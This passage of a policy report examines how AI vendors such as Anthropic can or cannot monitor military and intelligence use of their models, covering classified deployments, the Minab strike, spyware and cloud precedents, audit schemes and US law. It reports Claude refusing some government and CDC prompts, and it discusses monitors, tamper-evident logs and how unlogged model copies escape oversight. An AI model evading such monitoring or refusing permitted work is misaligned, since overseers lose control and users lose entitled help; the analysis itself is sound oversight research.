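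The integrator's software then checks which databases the analyst may open. It pulls the suspect's call records, perhaps adds some purchased location data, and writes a prompt that combines these with her question. It may split the job into a dozen prompts. The integrator can keep a fuller record than anyone else involved, because its software has the question, the data and the analyst's name in one place. The integrator could also program the software to reject certain queries or require a supervisor's approval. Anthropic would have to ask the integrator's staff about the records, and whether the staff can read them later depends on their clearances and their contract.

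The prompt reaches a copy of Claude Gov on servers inside the classified network, where its monitor records a risk score that Anthropic can't read. Anthropic can't see the prompt either, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found. Whoever runs the network can presumably read the scores. The monitor can't block anything, so the only thing Anthropic built that could stop the request is Claude itself, which might refuse because of its training. If it did, the analyst would see the refusal but Anthropic wouldn't.

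Claude's answer goes back through the integrator's software, which may attach it to a map or a case file. The end use comes later and may leave no trace in the software. If the answer is a list of names, the analyst may throw it away or put it in a briefing that another officer uses to plan a raid. Even with the complete transcript, a vendor would have to guess which happened. OpenAI has this problem too, even if its filters and cleared staff work exactly as it describes.

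The same prompt sent to the ordinary commercial Claude would pass through safeguards that report to Anthropic and can sometimes intervene. On the classified network, the customer itself holds the evidence of whether it complies with the usage policy.

As a result, Anthropic may learn that Claude refused a request, but nobody tells it when Claude answers a prohibited one. Customers have every reason to mention a refusal that gets in their way. Anthropic found out, for example, that Claude had refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

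### Control before delivery

Few companies' descriptions of their own products are tested as well as Anthropic's was. Anthropic had a motive to describe itself as powerless, because the government was accusing it of being able to disable Claude in the middle of a war, but the government had at least as strong a motive to prove that it could. At a hearing in the California case, the government's lawyer did not dispute that Anthropic can't alter Claude on government systems, S&P Global reported, but argued that the company might tamper with future updates. The government later backed away from its claim of backdoor access. Anthropic's account is also embarrassing for the company, since it means Anthropic risked its Pentagon business for two prohibitions it could not enforce.

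The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, asked both sides whether Anthropic can affect its models before or after delivery, according to the law firm Jones Walker. Anthropic answered in its brief that it can influence them "only prior to operational deployment". The court's ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), treats that influence as substantial. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these have more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The Pentagon can't escape the restrictions by keeping an old model forever, because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", according to a line of the ruling quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

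The two courts' descriptions are compatible because Anthropic can't intervene in a request in progress, but it can decide months earlier which kinds of requests the next model will tend to refuse.

Blocking a prohibited use works best when the wording of the request reveals it. Anthropic has blocked Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and a question about producing nerve gas looks much the same whoever sends it. An analyst's question about a suspect's contacts is harder to judge. It may amount to surveillance of Americans, depending on whose records the integrator's software fetched. Whether that surveillance is "mass" depends on how many such questions the whole unit asks in a month, which Claude can't tell from one conversation.

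Anthropic could train Claude Gov to refuse every request to profile a person, but the model would then also refuse to profile foreign spies, which the usage policy allows. The Pentagon would also probably notice. It and the cloud companies test each new model with prompts that imitate real tasks and compare the answers with those of earlier models and of people, so a sweeping new refusal should show up. The Pentagon could then decline the model.

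### The raid in Venezuela

American forces reportedly used Claude in the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026. Anthropic had no log to consult afterwards, and according to Emil Michael, it asked Palantir instead. Employees of an integrator like Palantir may know roughly how a customer uses their product, and they may be willing to talk. But they are limited in what they can say about a secret operation, and the integrator has its own relationship with the Pentagon to protect.

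Asking about the use hurt Anthropic. Michael wrote that the episode "raised material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working", and that the prime contractor's terms clearly permitted the use. Anthropic suggested it was a misunderstanding.

The California court could not tell what had prompted the question, but the D.C. Circuit describes a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an ongoing operation, which left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would perform. In both accounts, a vendor without logs could find out about a use only by asking, and the Pentagon then cited the question as a reason not to trust the vendor, so another vendor's lawyers would probably now advise against asking.

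### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab. Amnesty International counted more than 150 dead, including at least 120 children. Investigations by Amnesty, Human Rights Watch and several news organisations concluded that the missile was probably an American-made Tomahawk.

Olson's (2026) *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Central Command was using Claude in that campaign to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. This does not show that Claude had any part in choosing the school. Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* cites a *New York Times* report that outdated targeting data may have led to the strike. American officials also told the *Times* that AI was unlikely to be to blame,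 according to a discussion on Science Friday.

Outdated data doesn't rule out a mistake by the model, though. If an officer gave Claude an old file that listed the building as military, Claude might have repeated the error, or flagged the file's age and been ignored. Claude might also never have been given the file. The prompts and answers would resolve much of this, and if anyone has them, the Pentagon does.

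In June, Amodei was asked about the strike. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) quotes him as saying "we don't know exactly how these models were used". In the same answer he said that Anthropic's principle that a human makes the final decision "was obeyed here". The Next Web points out that he couldn't know the principle was obeyed without knowing how the models were used. He may have been reasoning from how Maven works, since its operators approve or reject each proposed target. That is a fair inference about the software's design, but it isn't evidence of what an officer did on the morning of 28 February.

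The pace of the campaign weakens the inference. Central Command struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, and reportedly 13,000 by 6 April. Many officers work at once, and planners may have prepared some targets long before the war, so these figures can't be used to work out how long anyone spent on each one. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who created Project Maven, warned in June that integrating Claude could dilute human judgement. "You may have a thousand targets, but are they the right targets?" he asked. A record of how long each officer looked at a target before approving it would do much to answer his question. Anthropic has no access to such a record, and nobody has made public any contractual right it has to one.

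People with much more power than Anthropic have also struggled to find out. Four months after the strike, the Pentagon still had not released its investigation. According to Amnesty International USA, the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to limit Hegseth's travel money until he released it.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft is the clearest example of a large vendor discovering and stopping a military use that it prohibited. In August 2025 the *Guardian*, with the Israeli outlets *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence agency, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Many of the recordings were in data centres in the Netherlands.

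Microsoft had reviewed its work for the Israeli military that spring and said it had found no evidence that its technology was used to harm people in Gaza. After the press reports, it hired outside lawyers and reviewed the work again. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services because it does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

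Microsoft reached this decision by reviewing its own business records, such as accounts, contracts and internal messages, without opening the customer's files. The records supported parts of the reporting, including how much storage the Israeli defence ministry was using in the Netherlands. A vendor that bills by the terabyte necessarily knows roughly how much a customer stores and where. The same records had existed in the spring, but since then people who knew what the recordings were had talked to journalists, and Smith acknowledged that the reporters had information Microsoft couldn't get for itself.

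Microsoft could stop the use comparatively easily because the files were on its machines under an ordinary commercial arrangement, but it acted late. The *Guardian* reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. The surveillance probably continued after Microsoft ended its involvement.

Anthropic could not have repeated this with Claude Gov. It had no bill showing how much a particular unit stored and no account to close inside the Pentagon's network. It would also have needed a source willing to leak American secrets, which is far more dangerous than describing a commercial cloud account to a reporter.

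### The Nimbus contract

A vendor that owns the servers may still have given up the right to cut off a customer. Google and Amazon have sold cloud services to the Israeli government since 2021 under a $1.2 billion contract called Nimbus. In October 2025 the same three outlets reported, partly from leaked finance-ministry documents, that the contract forbids both companies from suspending or restricting Israel's access, even if a use breaches their terms of service. Neither company has published the contract. Google has said that the work is not directed at weapons or intelligence services.

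If the reports are accurate, Israel anticipated the kind of decision Microsoft later made and negotiated protection against it. If Amazon then learned from the press that Unit 8200's recordings had been moved to its servers, it might have no contractual right to remove them. Amazon could break the contract, but an Israeli court might award damages against it.

*The Intercept* reported in May 2025 that, before Google signed its deal with Israel, its staff had warned that the company would have very limited visibility into what Israel did with its products. The deal also set up a team of Israeli Google employees with security clearances, who would receive information from the government that they could not share with the rest of the company. Some Google employees would then know about a use but be unable to act on it.

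Outsiders know about Nimbus mainly because somebody leaked its terms. They know much less about the uses.

### Spyware, where the victim has the evidence

NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells governments a program called Pegasus that secretly takes over a phone and copies its messages. NSO has long claimed that it can find out how a customer used Pegasus and disconnect a customer that abused it, two powers that AI vendors lack. It says that it doesn't watch whom its customers target, but that the system keeps a log that a customer can't alter and must, by contract, hand over in an investigation. In 2021 NSO said it had disconnected five customers for abuse. According to court filings unsealed in 2024, in a lawsuit brought by WhatsApp, the number was ten.

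A vendor that is closely involved in each use of its product can cut a customer off at once. In NSO's case, WhatsApp's lawyers argued from the testimony of NSO's own staff that a customer does little more than enter a phone number, after which NSO's system breaks into the phone.

The audits are harder to trust, because NSO decides when to hold one and outsiders can't check the results. Amnesty's technical staff, WhatsApp, and Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, uncovered many of the known abuses by finding traces of Pegasus on victims' phones or WhatsApp's servers. One exception came in August 2020, when NSO had its adviser Cherie Blair warn a lawyer for Princess Haya of Jordan that someone might have hacked the lawyer's phone and the princess's. An English court later found that agents of the princess's former husband, the ruler of Dubai, had probably done it, and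 NSO ended the contract. A Citizen Lab researcher had independently traced the hacking around the time of Blair's warning.

Spyware infects its target's phone, and laboratory examination of infected phones has been the most effective way to detect what NSO's customers do. AI analysis doesn't require access to the target's device, so an Ohio resident whose location records Claude has summarised has no infected phone to have examined. This makes the logs more important for detection.

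A government can also refuse to let a vendor check the logs. Paragon, another Israeli-founded spyware company, said in 2025 that it had offered Italy a way to check whether anyone had used its product against an Italian journalist. Italy declined, and Paragon said it ended its contracts there as a result. Italian intelligence officials disputed parts of this account but confirmed that they turned the offer down, because accepting would have exposed their activities to a foreign company. Their objection was reasonable, since a list of the people an intelligence agency is watching is among its most valuable secrets. American officials would make much the same objection to Anthropic.

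### Open-weight models

Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, it doesn't know who has them. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military, warfare and espionage uses. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had adapted a Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions, and that some of the researchers worked at the Academy of Military Science, the People's Liberation Army's leading research body.

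Reuters found this in a paper the researchers had published. If they had not published it, Meta would almost certainly not have known. Meta replied that any use by the Chinese military was unauthorised. The licence allowed Meta to end the researchers' rights and require them to delete the model, but it could not check that they did, and it had little prospect of enforcing an American licence against the Chinese army. Days later, Meta announced an exception to its own rule, allowing American national-security agencies and their contractors to use Llama.

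ChatBIT may not have mattered much. The researchers had tuned an old, fairly small model on about 100,000 military dialogue records, and Reuters could not establish how capable it was or whether any unit had adopted it. The case is still good evidence about control, because Meta would have had no more control over the tool if it had been excellent.

A developer of an open-weight model still has influence through training, but less than Anthropic has. Anyone with the parameters can train the model further and remove many of its refusals. The Pentagon could do this to an open-weight model from Reflection without telling the company, if its contract allowed it.

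### Checking use without exposing secrets

In these cases the vendor or the public learned of a use from a leak, a published paper, a victim's phone or a question to a business partner. A vendor could not rely on any of these. A better system would have to let somebody check whether a customer was keeping a promise without revealing to the vendor what the customer was doing.

As an easy first step, the Pentagon could send Anthropic a quarterly count of how many Claude Gov prompts received high risk scores in each category, without the text of the prompts. A jump in the counts might reveal an operation in preparation, so the Pentagon would have to delay and round them. The larger weakness is that the scores are based on wording. Much of an intelligence analyst's legitimate work involves alarming language, and the counts could not distinguish it from misuse.

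Somebody therefore has to read the prompts. The obvious candidate is the Pentagon's inspector general, who investigates the department from inside and employs people with clearances. The integrator's software would save each request with the data it drew on, the model's answer and what the officer did next. The inspector general's staff would read a random sample along with the highest-scoring requests, and tell the vendor only whether they had found a breach of a particular clause.

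A standard technique would let a vendor confirm that nobody had edited the log before the inspectors saw it. At the end of each day, the Pentagon computes a hash, a short string of characters calculated from that day's log and the previous day's hash, and gives it to the vendor. The vendor can't reconstruct the log from the hash. But if an official later deletes a line, the hashes recalculated from that day onward won't match the vendor's, and an inspector who compares them will notice. Inspectors can't use hashes to detect a request that was never logged, so they would also have to compare the log with the servers' own count of how much text the model had processed. Neither check would detect the use of a second, unrecorded copy of the model on another network.

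The inspector general's independence is a harder problem. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general in January 2025, along with those of many other agencies. The law also lets the defence secretary block an investigation that involves intelligence or operational plans if he considers it necessary for national security, though he must tell Congress. A vendor that distrusts the Pentagon's leadership would have good reason to want someone else to investigate.

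A vendor could ask for an auditor from outside the department whom both sides accept. The auditor would hold a clearance, read the logs in a secure room, and report in a form agreed beforehand. American surveillance law already has something similar. Justice Department lawyers routinely review searches that FBI agents make in a database of communications collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, and report violations to a special court. A ruling by that court, made public in 2023, disclosed more than 278,000 improper searches. The reviewers work for the same government and did not prevent those searches. But because the FBI logs its searches, they caught misuse of a secret system on a large scale, which no AI vendor has shown it can do.

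Vendor engineers on site would notice things that logs don't record, such as an officer approving targets without looking at them. But they would depend on the customer they were watching. Anthropic told the appeals court that any of its cleared engineers working with a deployed model would get their access solely from the Pentagon and be subject to its oversight. The *Guardian* reported that Microsoft executives suspected some employees in Israel had not been fully open about what they knew of Unit 8200's work. An engineer who has spent a year helping a unit may come to see its use of the model as reasonable, or may not want to lose the posting. A contract could help by naming a cleared official outside the unit to whom the engineer may report a suspected breach.

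None of these designs gives a vendor the veto that Hegseth objects to. An inspector general or a cleared auditor is accountable to the government or bound by the terms it has signed, and the vendor learns only whether the customer has kept to the agreement. The Pentagon could still object to the cost, or to anyone reviewing how its lawyers interpret a clause.

How useful an audit is depends on what the system is used for. A surveillance programme may run for years, so an auditor who finds it after three months can still prevent most of the harm. A missile strike is over long before anyone samples the log, so a check on targeting has to come before the officer's approval. The natural place for that check is the integrator's software, which could, for instance, withhold a target until an officer had opened a recent image of the building and confirmed the image's date. The Pentagon would control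 the check and could switch it off, but the log would show that it had been switched off.

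## Whether existing law is limit enough, and what Congress has proposed

An auditor can check the Pentagon's use of a model only against written limits, and a contract that allows any lawful use sets no limit beyond the law. The most specific American rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite. Far more law covers surveillance, but its main parts date from before an agency could buy location data on a whole city's residents from a data broker.

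### Directive 3000.09

Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It permits such weapons if their design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment". American officials have described "appropriate" as a flexible word whose meaning depends on the weapon and the kind of war. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites a Congressional Research Service specialist who confirms that a person need only assess the area and decide to send the weapon in.

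The directive's most demanding requirement is a review by senior officials. Before formal development of an autonomous weapon begins, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it. A second review takes place before troops use the weapon, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. These officials can reject a careless design, and the need to persuade them probably discourages some. But they all belong to the department seeking the weapon. Emil Michael held one of these posts when he negotiated with Anthropic.

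Many systems are exempt from this review, including semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, and supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles. The Pentagon had therefore already exempted something close to the missile-defence case that Michael put to Anthropic. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review for "urgent military need". The directive covers weapons, so it does not seem to cover a language model that proposes targets for an officer to approve.

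The law of armed conflict applies to every weapon. It forbids attacks on civilians and attacks likely to harm too many civilians relative to the expected military advantage. A commander who launched an autonomous weapon knowing that it couldn't tell soldiers from farmers would break that law. But the law doesn't clearly require a person to choose each target, so a weapon that could make this distinction about as well as human soldiers do would probably be lawful.

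The directive may already have changed. On 5 June 2026, President Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to update it and told him to review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). Trump's memorandum also rescinded one that President Biden had signed in October 2024, as Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* points out. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth that a rapid rewrite could put American troops and allies at risk, and asked what he would do about that risk if the new version shortened testing or left commanders less room for judgement.

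The 90 days ended on 3 September, and it is unclear whether Hegseth has issued a new version. The 2024 defence authorization act requires him to brief the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change, but it doesn't require him to tell the public. A vendor whose contract relies on "Department policy", as OpenAI's published clause on human control does, may not know what limit its contract currently sets.

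### What the law says about watching Americans

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and the government usually needs a warrant to search someone's home or phone. For decades the Supreme Court held that people lose most of this protection for records they give to a business, such as a bank. It made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), ruling that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location records from a phone company, because the records reveal so much about a person's life. But the police in that case had compelled the company to hand over the records. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not read the ruling as requiring a warrant for data it buys.

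Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 1978, after investigators found that agencies had spied on political activists. Under the act, an agency generally needs an order from a special court to wiretap someone in the United States for intelligence purposes. The act regulates only particular methods of collection, which don't include buying a database. A 1986 law on electronic communications has a similar gap. It stops phone and internet companies from volunteering customer records to the government, but a broker that gets location data from a weather app can generally sell that data to the government.

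Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, governs much of the intelligence work that these statutes do not cover. Agencies may collect information about Americans only for an authorised purpose and under procedures approved by the attorney general. Pentagon intelligence staff, for example, may not collect information about Americans solely to monitor constitutionally protected speech or protest. But the Pentagon's 2016 manual treats data that the public can buy as publicly available, a category with fairly loose rules. A president can also amend the order without asking Congress.

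These gaps matter more than they did when the rules were new. In a report that became public in 2023, advisers to the Director of National Intelligence concluded that commercial data now covers nearly everyone, in detail that agencies could once obtain only by targeting a particular person. The House passed a bill in April 2024 to stop agencies from buying records they would otherwise need a court order to get, but the Senate did not pass it. Trump's June memorandum doesn't close the gap either, because it bars "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" and so still allows purchases that are authorised and lawful.

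### One purchase of location data

Suppose a Pentagon intelligence unit wants to find everyone who has met a foreign spy in a city of a million people. It buys six months of phone-location records for the whole city, which carry advertising identifiers instead of names. An analyst gives the records to a model and asks it to work out where each phone is overnight, match those addresses to names in property records, and list who regularly meets whom.

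The purchase is probably lawful, because no federal statute clearly requires a warrant for it and the unit has the foreign-intelligence purpose that the executive order requires. The analysis is probably lawful too, since the law mostly restricts how an agency collects, keeps and shares data, and places few limits on what it infers from data it already holds. The unit would have to justify keeping the results on residents who turned out to have no connection to the spy, and a cautious lawyer might insist on a narrower search.

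A judge could disagree. The Supreme Court reasoned in *Carpenter* that a long series of location records exposes a person's life, and a model that names the owner of every phone does this to a whole city. But somebody would have to sue, and a resident of this city would have the same problem as the lawyers, journalists and human-rights groups who challenged a secret surveillance programme. The Court turned them away in 2013 because they couldn't show that the government had intercepted their messages or was about to.

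Anthropic's terms would forbid the request on almost any reading of "mass surveillance". OpenAI's published terms would probably also forbid it, since they cover deliberate tracking with bought data. Because the analyst asked for every owner's name, the Pentagon could not easily argue that it was tracking the spy and that the residents were incidental. OpenAI's separate exclusion of the intelligence agencies may not apply to this unit.

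Small changes to the request change the answers. If the analyst asks about only one American who met the spy, Anthropic's ban doesn't apply, because following one person isn't mass surveillance, but OpenAI's wording might still forbid it. If the unit just wants a list of people who attend protests, without having a spy in mind, the request breaks the Pentagon's own rules as well as both companies' terms. In that case, an any-lawful-use term is strict enough as written.

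Amodei's claim that this kind of analysis "isn't illegal" is therefore slightly too strong, because its legality depends on the agency's purpose and the courts could still rule it illegal. But the claim is nearly right about the case that worries him, in which an agency with a legitimate purpose profiles a great many people unconnected to that purpose.

### The case for leaving the limits to Congress

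Members of Congress have to stand for election, which a vendor's executives don't, and unlike the Pentagon, they don't run the operations they would be restricting.

Unlike a contract, a law against profiling Americans would cover every vendor's model, including an open-weight model that an agency runs itself. Vendors would no longer lose business by refusing to support profiling, since competitors couldn't lawfully support it either. Congress can also back a rule with criminal penalties, a right for victims to sue, or funding cuts.

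Statutes are also harder to undo. Hegseth can rewrite Directive 3000.09 without a vote, but repealing a law takes both chambers and the President's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. This also makes it harder to fix a technical rule that Congress gets wrong. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress consider putting some or all of the directive into law while keeping the Pentagon's power to waive parts of it. If Congress writes stricter rules, they suggest it consider having them expire after a year or two unless it renews them.

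Even supporters of vendor limits can accept most of the argument that Congress should set the rules. It is harder to decide what to do until a statute exists. Contract limits don't reduce Congress's power in the meantime, since it can override them whenever it likes. The argument for Congress therefore doesn't imply, as is sometimes suggested, that vendors should accept any lawful use until it acts.

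### The bills of June 2026

Members of Congress, mostly Democrats, introduced several bills on military AI within a few weeks of one another. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) lists five groups of sponsors. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill on 2 June that would ban the use of AI in targeting nuclear weapons. On 4 June, Senator Mark Kelly introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, which would set requirements for human judgement when autonomous weapons use force. Senator Elissa Slotkin had a separate proposal.

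Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would set design and safety requirements for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Covering semi-autonomous weapons is significant because they do not go through the Pentagon's senior review.

Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the most influential bill on 8 June. The bill text on Coons's website (U.S. Senate, 2026) would have the Pentagon sort its autonomous weapons and AI capabilities by how much human judgement each needs to limit the danger to its own staff and to civilians, with some exemptions. Operators would need a way to shut down a system that behaved illegally or in unintended ways. Because the bill includes AI capabilities that aren't weapons, it could cover software that only proposes targets.

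Two bills before the U.S. Congress define autonomous weapons differently. One covers weapons that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human intervention, while the other uses the phrase "select and engage". A weapon that picks out a tank by itself but waits for an officer's permission to fire could be autonomous under the first definition but not the second. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that this lack of an agreed meaning has become a serious gap as the Pentagon pushes AI into weapons. A vendor that wants to ban autonomous weapons by contract has the same drafting problem.

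### The defence authorization act for 2027

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act nearly every year to set military policy, and members attach smaller bills to it because they expect it to become law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 act on 10 June, two days after Coons and Reed introduced their bill. The committee's Republican majority accepted text that largely follows that bill and substantial parts of Kelly's.

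The committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but listed what a system must have to meet it. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, interrupt it and take manual control if something fails. It would also require the system to keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. After a strike like the one in Minab, investigators could use such records to check whether software covered by the rules had helped choose the building.

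The draft would also write the Pentagon's existing senior review into law, create a database of failures and near misses, and prohibit the use of AI in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The committee gave the Pentagon's operational testing office the job of checking that weapons work in realistic conditions. The Pentagon had just proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds, so the office might not be able to do much of this checking.

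None of this would enact Anthropic's first prohibition. The committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It wanted a person to bear "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force, but a commander can bear that responsibility without approving each shot. Basumallik and colleagues add that the draft doesn't mention the waiver in Directive 3000.09, so it is unclear whether the deputy secretary could still waive the review in an emergency.

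The draft may have been stricter on surveillance. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), it would ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. Read literally, that would forbid every version of the location-data request, including the one about a single American, and would go further than either vendor's terms. It would also stop military counterintelligence staff from using AI to track a foreign spy in Virginia, so the text probably contains exceptions, and the ban's reach would depend heavily on how broad they are. The Arms Control Association found the committee's protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in other Democratic senators' bills.

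The House committee's draft asked for less. It gave the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons and required procedures for identifying the people who authorise, supervise and end each use of force. The procedures would help establish who was responsible for a mistake, but the Pentagon would still write most of the policy. The House may have amended the section before passing the bill on 22 July.

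The full Senate failed to take up its committee's bill on 14 July, when a 50 to 46 vote fell short of the 60 votes needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). On 22 October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to put "robust guardrails" in the act, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a compromise that negotiators had based on the House's bill and the Senate committee's draft. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) opens with titles on procurement and research that include several sections on autonomy. Section 113 concerns standards for autonomous defences against small drones, section 226 sets "operational autonomy requirements" for crewless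 ships, and section 241 calls for a plan on drone formations. Judging by their headings, these sections are about building and fielding such systems.

The Senate committee had put its limits much later in its own bill. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) shows that section 1647 covers policy for autonomous weapons and AI, and section 1653 covers human oversight of the use of force. It is unclear whether the negotiators kept, rewrote or dropped these sections. Basumallik and colleagues had cautioned in July that the final text might differ substantially from the drafts. The committee's version is good evidence of what senators from both parties would accept in June, but it is not law. On the day of its release, the compromise still needed votes in both chambers and the President's signature.

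### Delay, secret uses and laws against vendors' limits

Congress has been slow to restrict autonomous weapons. The 2024 act required briefings on changes to Directive 3000.09, the 2025 act required yearly reports on lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029, and the 2026 act required notice of waivers. These provisions keep the committees informed but don't forbid anything. The 2026 act also orders the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems, but not until January 2028, and by then developers will have replaced most of the models now in use.

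The Coons–Reed bill shows that a committee can move within days when its leaders agree. Speed also matters less for some rules. A rule against profiling Americans without a warrant should last much longer than a rule about how reliable a weapon must be, which may be out of date within two years.

Secrecy is a more serious problem. The bulk collection of Americans' phone records rested on a secret court's reading of the law. Some committee members in Congress knew but couldn't tell anyone, and the public learned of it from a leak in 2013. Congress ended the programme two years later. Under an any-lawful-use term, the government may likewise be relying on an interpretation of "lawful" that neither the vendor nor the public has seen.

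Congress can reduce this problem by requiring the Pentagon to report without being asked. Under the 2026 act, when the Pentagon waives Directive 3000.09, it must send the defence committees an unclassified notice within 30 days, with the reasons and the expected duration. But the act doesn't require a new notice if the waiver runs longer than expected. The assessments due in 2028 cover only systems with at least 500 users a year, and Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have far fewer. For example, the assessments could leave out a system used only by a targeting cell of thirty officers.

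When the Pentagon ignores such duties, Congress can withhold something the department wants. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, notes that the Senate's draft restricts officials' travel until they meet set objectives. This may speed up a late report, but it doesn't help when the committees don't know that a programme exists.

If Congress decides, it might decide against the vendors. It has already used the defence act to keep suppliers out. The 2019 act effectively barred the government from using Huawei and ZTE equipment, and the 2026 act banned certain foreign AI products, such as DeepSeek's. Congress could also write the any-lawful-use term into law and forbid the Pentagon to sign anything narrower. An American company could then still refuse to sell, but it couldn't sell with conditions.

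Trump has already moved partly in this direction without Congress. In the June memorandum, the White House told agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system the agencies depend on, disable it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but an agency head can grant exceptions of up to a year.

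This affects OpenAI's approach more than Anthropic's, because the discretion OpenAI claims over its filters sounds very much like the ability to prevent a use. If agencies apply the memorandum strictly, OpenAI would have to give up that discretion. A future president could withdraw the memorandum, but if Congress wrote the same requirement into law, OpenAI would need another act of Congress to get its discretion back.

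## Whether a vendor's restrictions are a security risk: the sanctions and the court rulings

Three months before that memorandum, the Trump administration punished Anthropic for keeping restrictions on Claude by designating the company a supply-chain risk. It argued that Anthropic's control over Claude endangered the military. Two federal courts have since reviewed the designation under different statutes and reached opposite results.

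### The posts, the designations and the removal order

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February 2026, the day of Hegseth's deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this ban covered even non-military uses, so a shipyard that used Claude to write job adverts would have had to stop or give up its Navy work.

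Civilian agencies complied quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately. The Treasury and the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees mortgage finance, announced they were ending all use of Anthropic's products.

Emil Michael, who was still negotiating with Anthropic, set out the Pentagon's reasons afterwards in a four-page memorandum on 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors (secret means of access), and that it might "drift" as Anthropic added new data. He also thought the risk had grown during the negotiations, because Anthropic had insisted on its terms, criticised the Pentagon in the press and questioned the use of Claude in an operation.

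Hegseth signed formal determinations under both statutes on 3 March, and Anthropic learned of them the next day. That same morning, Michael emailed the company about its latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and extended the ban to contractors' work for the department. Bot Mutiny, drawing on the appeals court's opinion, dates the order to 6 March, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dates it to 5 March.

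More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of sanctions would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

### Two statutes on supply-chain risk

Congress passed the older statute, *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk* (10 U.S.C. 3252), in the defence authorization act for 2011 because it worried that an enemy could attack military networks through the global electronics industry. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and gives similar powers to agency heads across the government. The two statutes differ in a few words that mattered a great deal to Anthropic.

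| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| To what end | To surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise degrade the system | To surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise manipulate the product or the information on it |
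| What it covers | National-security systems and items bought for them | Information technology in general, including cloud services |
| What the agency must find | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
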